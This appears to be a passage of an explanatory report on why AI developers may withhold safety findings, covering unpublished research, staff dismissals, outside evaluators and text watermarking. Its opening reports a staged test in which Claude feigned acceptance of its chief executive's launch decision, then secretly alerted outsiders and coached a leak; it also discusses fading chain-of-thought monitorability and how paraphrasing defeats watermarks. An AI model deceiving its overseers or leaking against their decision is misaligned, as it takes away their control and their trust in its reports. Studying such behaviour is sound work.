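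He was commenting on a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of the company and discovered that a forthcoming model had apparently failed a safety test. A simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and decided to launch anyway. Claude told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers and coached a junior employee on how to leak the evidence.

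Shenk's explanation does not fit this result very well. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses that let it read their email and files, and few of them want an assistant that leaks them. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and voluntarily published the result, even though doing so could reduce its sales. However, readers could easily discount a scenario that researchers had built to produce trouble, and many would have sympathised with Claude. Anthropic's 14,000-word post also did not mention that the boss in the story was Amodei, whose name appeared only in the transcripts.

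### Research that the companies did not publish

Most of the safety research inside AI companies probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, reaches this conclusion from public sources and conversations with current and former employees. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Much safety work is engineering that no journal would want. Publishing some results would help criminals, and publishing some early ones would cause a false alarm.

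The essay also lists less innocent reasons. A company may want customers to think it alone is safe, or may avoid publishing a problem it has not solved. It may also keep quiet about a way to make its models safer that costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company was not using it. Liggett's lawyers had a similar fear about XA. Nobody has produced an example from an AI company, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

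*On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting testimony from OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that the company should publish more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of its work on risks to human survival was published, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance on several projects. All three could be right, because French-Owen was talking mainly about practical safety work and the other two about a narrower subject.

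The best evidence that companies sometimes withhold safety knowledge comes from the self-driving car industry. The essay describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked people in the industry why firms rarely share crash data, and the interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Car makers are a useful comparison because buyers already care whether a self-driving car crashes. If AI customers come to care as much about safety, AI companies will have the same reason to keep what they know to themselves.

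#### OpenAI's economic research

The most prominent accusation that OpenAI hides unwelcome research concerns jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a late 2025 WIRED report that the company had become more guarded about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, one of the researchers, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left.

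OpenAI denied it. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the work covered harms as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it was also expected to "take agency for the outcomes".

Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should publish a problem only when it can also offer a solution. A former policy researcher told the essay's author that it had become much harder to publish a problem on its own. Such a rule delays the worst findings longest, because the worst problems are the ones without solutions.

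Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of OpenAI's public affairs, which adds to the suspicion. Still, nobody has named a finding that OpenAI withheld. Economists elsewhere can also study employment without OpenAI's help, although they cannot see how people use ChatGPT at work. At most, the evidence supports the claim that OpenAI chose flattering results to promote, such as its finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

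When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he could not publish on everything he thought important. Google's chatbot had stalled in a similar way. Research can go unpublished like this without anybody deciding to hide it. Disapproval from senior people can have the same effect. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

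#### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to stop competitors from benefiting from them. Google had reason to regret publishing the transformer, which competitors had used to build their own models.

Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That would be concealment if the weakness affected users' safety, but not if it were only a low score on a general benchmark. They said DeepMind had also withheld research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company interested only in looking good would have wanted to publish that, so general caution probably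 explains some of these decisions.

A six-month embargo does more harm to a safety warning than to most research, because developers can release and replace a model in that time. Zeki suggested that the rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for researchers. The timing of the departures fits, but many of those who left went to OpenAI, where staff had similar complaints, so they may have had other reasons to go.

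### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives both sides' accounts.

Part of the background was a dispute about the chain of thought, the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer. Staff can read it for signs of trouble, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Newer designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before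 sharing it.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as a suspect and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

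OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the breach. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking the story and said it had damaged their campaign. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

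Outsiders cannot settle this. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most people who discussed the firings sided with the researchers, but they had not seen the results of the investigation. Wang says she was told that she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access, so it is unclear what she did wrong. In OpenAI's favour, all three had openly criticised the company or the industry while working at OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. A company may also reasonably object when staff discuss its most valuable secrets in self-deleting messages.

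Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the dismissals have probably made leaks less likely. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside safety groups or raise concerns. He is an interested party, but it would be surprising if nobody felt that way. Past cases of staff leaving and talking are therefore reassuring only if current staff would still dare to do the same.

The dispute is also hard to classify because OpenAI's secret may be both a design and a safety finding. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the ability to monitor models this way is fragile and getting worse. But Korbak had worked on finding out why it had dropped in models like Astra, so OpenAI presumably knows more about the cause than it has published. If the cause became known, competitors might copy the design and regulators might try to restrict it. OpenAI has a respectable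 reason to keep the cause from competitors, an excuse Liggett did not have for keeping its tumour counts from smokers, but the same secrecy also keeps the cause from regulators.

### What outside evaluators may report

Independent evaluators could examine a developer's secrets when the public cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the research organisation METR would get access much like an employee's, including office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may share most information with them, but not the designs of its models, because the company considers the risk of a leak too high. OpenAI said it had run a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company. According to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

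The redactions could have removed trade secrets, embarrassing results or both, and readers cannot tell which. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety at OpenAI, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had worried that METR would not get enough access. The dates OpenAI chose for that investigation already excluded the warnings of May and June.

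A redaction that evaluators can mention is still better than one they cannot, because readers can ask about missing information only if they know it is missing. An evaluator could also remove the uncertainty that Dye described by publishing a list of the tests a developer had run. Customers could then tell a developer with no results from one with results it would rather not show. Evaluators would need a contract that allowed them to publish the list without the developer's approval. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of continuous, employee-like access for evaluators, and OpenAI said it was finalising contracts, whose terms on publication will matter as much as their terms on access.

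### OpenAI's text watermark

A watermark for AI-generated text is an invention, so the question is whether OpenAI shelved it. As the model chooses each word from several likely ones, a secret key slightly influences the choice, and a detector with the same key can find the resulting pattern.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated for about two years whether to release a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. One source said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). An internal survey found that nearly a third of ChatGPT's users would be put off by a detector, according to The Decoder (2024). In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people favoured AI detection by four to one. Many people evidently want to know when others use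 AI but don't want their own use detected.

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave different reasons for holding the tool back. Anyone could defeat it by running the text through a translator or another AI model. The tool might also stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a language other than their first.

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. Anthropic responded by marking Claude's text worldwide (The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). In October OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but only in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

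OpenAI's published tests support its doubts. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the detector found the watermark in about 95 per cent of passages of roughly 300 words, but only 80 per cent of passages half as long. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing up to a quarter reduced it to 17 per cent. The detector also wrongly flags about one unmarked passage in a hundred. These figures may not apply to the earlier tool, which OpenAI had called effective even against paraphrasing.

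The watermark is therefore a plausible but unproven case of shelving. OpenAI's stated reasons were real, but it also knew that the tool would drive users away. Once it had to have a watermark in the EU, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not extend it to the rest of the world, and it is giving researchers access to detection first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) attributes this caution to the technology's limits. That is reasonable, but a fear of losing users would have led to the same choice.

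### Whether haste explains more than secrecy

Some harsh critics of OpenAI accuse it mainly of neglecting safety rather than hiding things. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

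David Robinson, who was responsible for safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 with a similar complaint. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company deals with problems only when they emerge and has far less rigour and back-up protection than nuclear power or aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His account is especially useful because his job would have put him in a good position to notice concealment, yet he blamed trial and error.

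Their account fits the record well. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack and overruled its testers on GPT-4o. It spent heavily on searching its old logs only after an attack, which is the pattern Robinson described. Christensen's theory would predict much the same, because no customer asks for a bad safety result.

A company in a hurry may still conceal results. It is likely to be embarrassed more often, which gives it more to hide. Managers also choose the pace. Leike's complaint is about priorities, and a manager who has repeatedly heard that a team lacks the resources to test a product is getting close to strategic ignorance.

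### Ranking the explanations

The best explanation depends on the kind of result the developer has. The table ranks the most likely reasons the public might not hear about a result promptly or might not benefit from it.

| Type of result | Most likely reason | Next most likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that users of a released model can see | Neglect: nobody measured it, or managers trusted other measurements | Strategic ignorance | Fairly high |
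| Harm to users that only the company's records can reveal | Concealment, by not publishing | A weak study that nobody thought worth publishing | Moderate |
| A break-in or other incident at an outside organisation | Neglect, if the victim hears late; a deliberate choice, if only the public is not told | Concealment from the victim | Moderate |
| A dangerous ability, or bad behaviour in a staged test | Caution about misuse, though companies often publish these results | Competition | Moderate |
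| A risk that comes from the design of a new model | Trade secrecy | Concealment from regulators and the public | Low |
| A safety measure that would cost users or sales | Shelving | Doubt that it works | Low |

The first ranking is the safest because hiding a visible fault gains a company so little. GPT-4o is the clearest example.

Concealment best fits cases where the harm shows up only in company records, mostly because of the incentives. The result would count against a product on sale, outsiders do not know the study exists, and no competitor can repeat it. Meta's pilot and its unpublished estimate of problematic use fit this pattern, as does OpenAI's leaked research on relationship advice. But companies do not always withhold such findings, since OpenAI published its estimate of how many users might be psychotic or manic. The case for concealment would be stronger if anyone had found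 an order to withhold a sound study.

Incidents need two explanations because the victim and the public hear about them separately. OpenAI probably told Services Australia so late because it was disorganised, not secretive, whereas Google deliberately kept its break-ins from the public. Disclosures by four developers in a single summer are a weak basis for a general rule.

The two ratings are low for different reasons. There is hardly any public evidence about design risks, because the companies keep their designs secret from nearly everyone, including the evaluators they invite in. There is plenty of evidence about the watermark, but it is mixed and comes from one case. A record of OpenAI's internal debate would help a lot, particularly if it showed whether opponents of release talked about translators or about the third of users who might leave.

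Dominance makes several of these explanations more likely. A leading developer has more users to lose and more reviewers who can block a paper. It also has the money to run studies that a start-up could not afford, so it will have more unwelcome results. A small company might have published nothing alarming because it never ran such studies.
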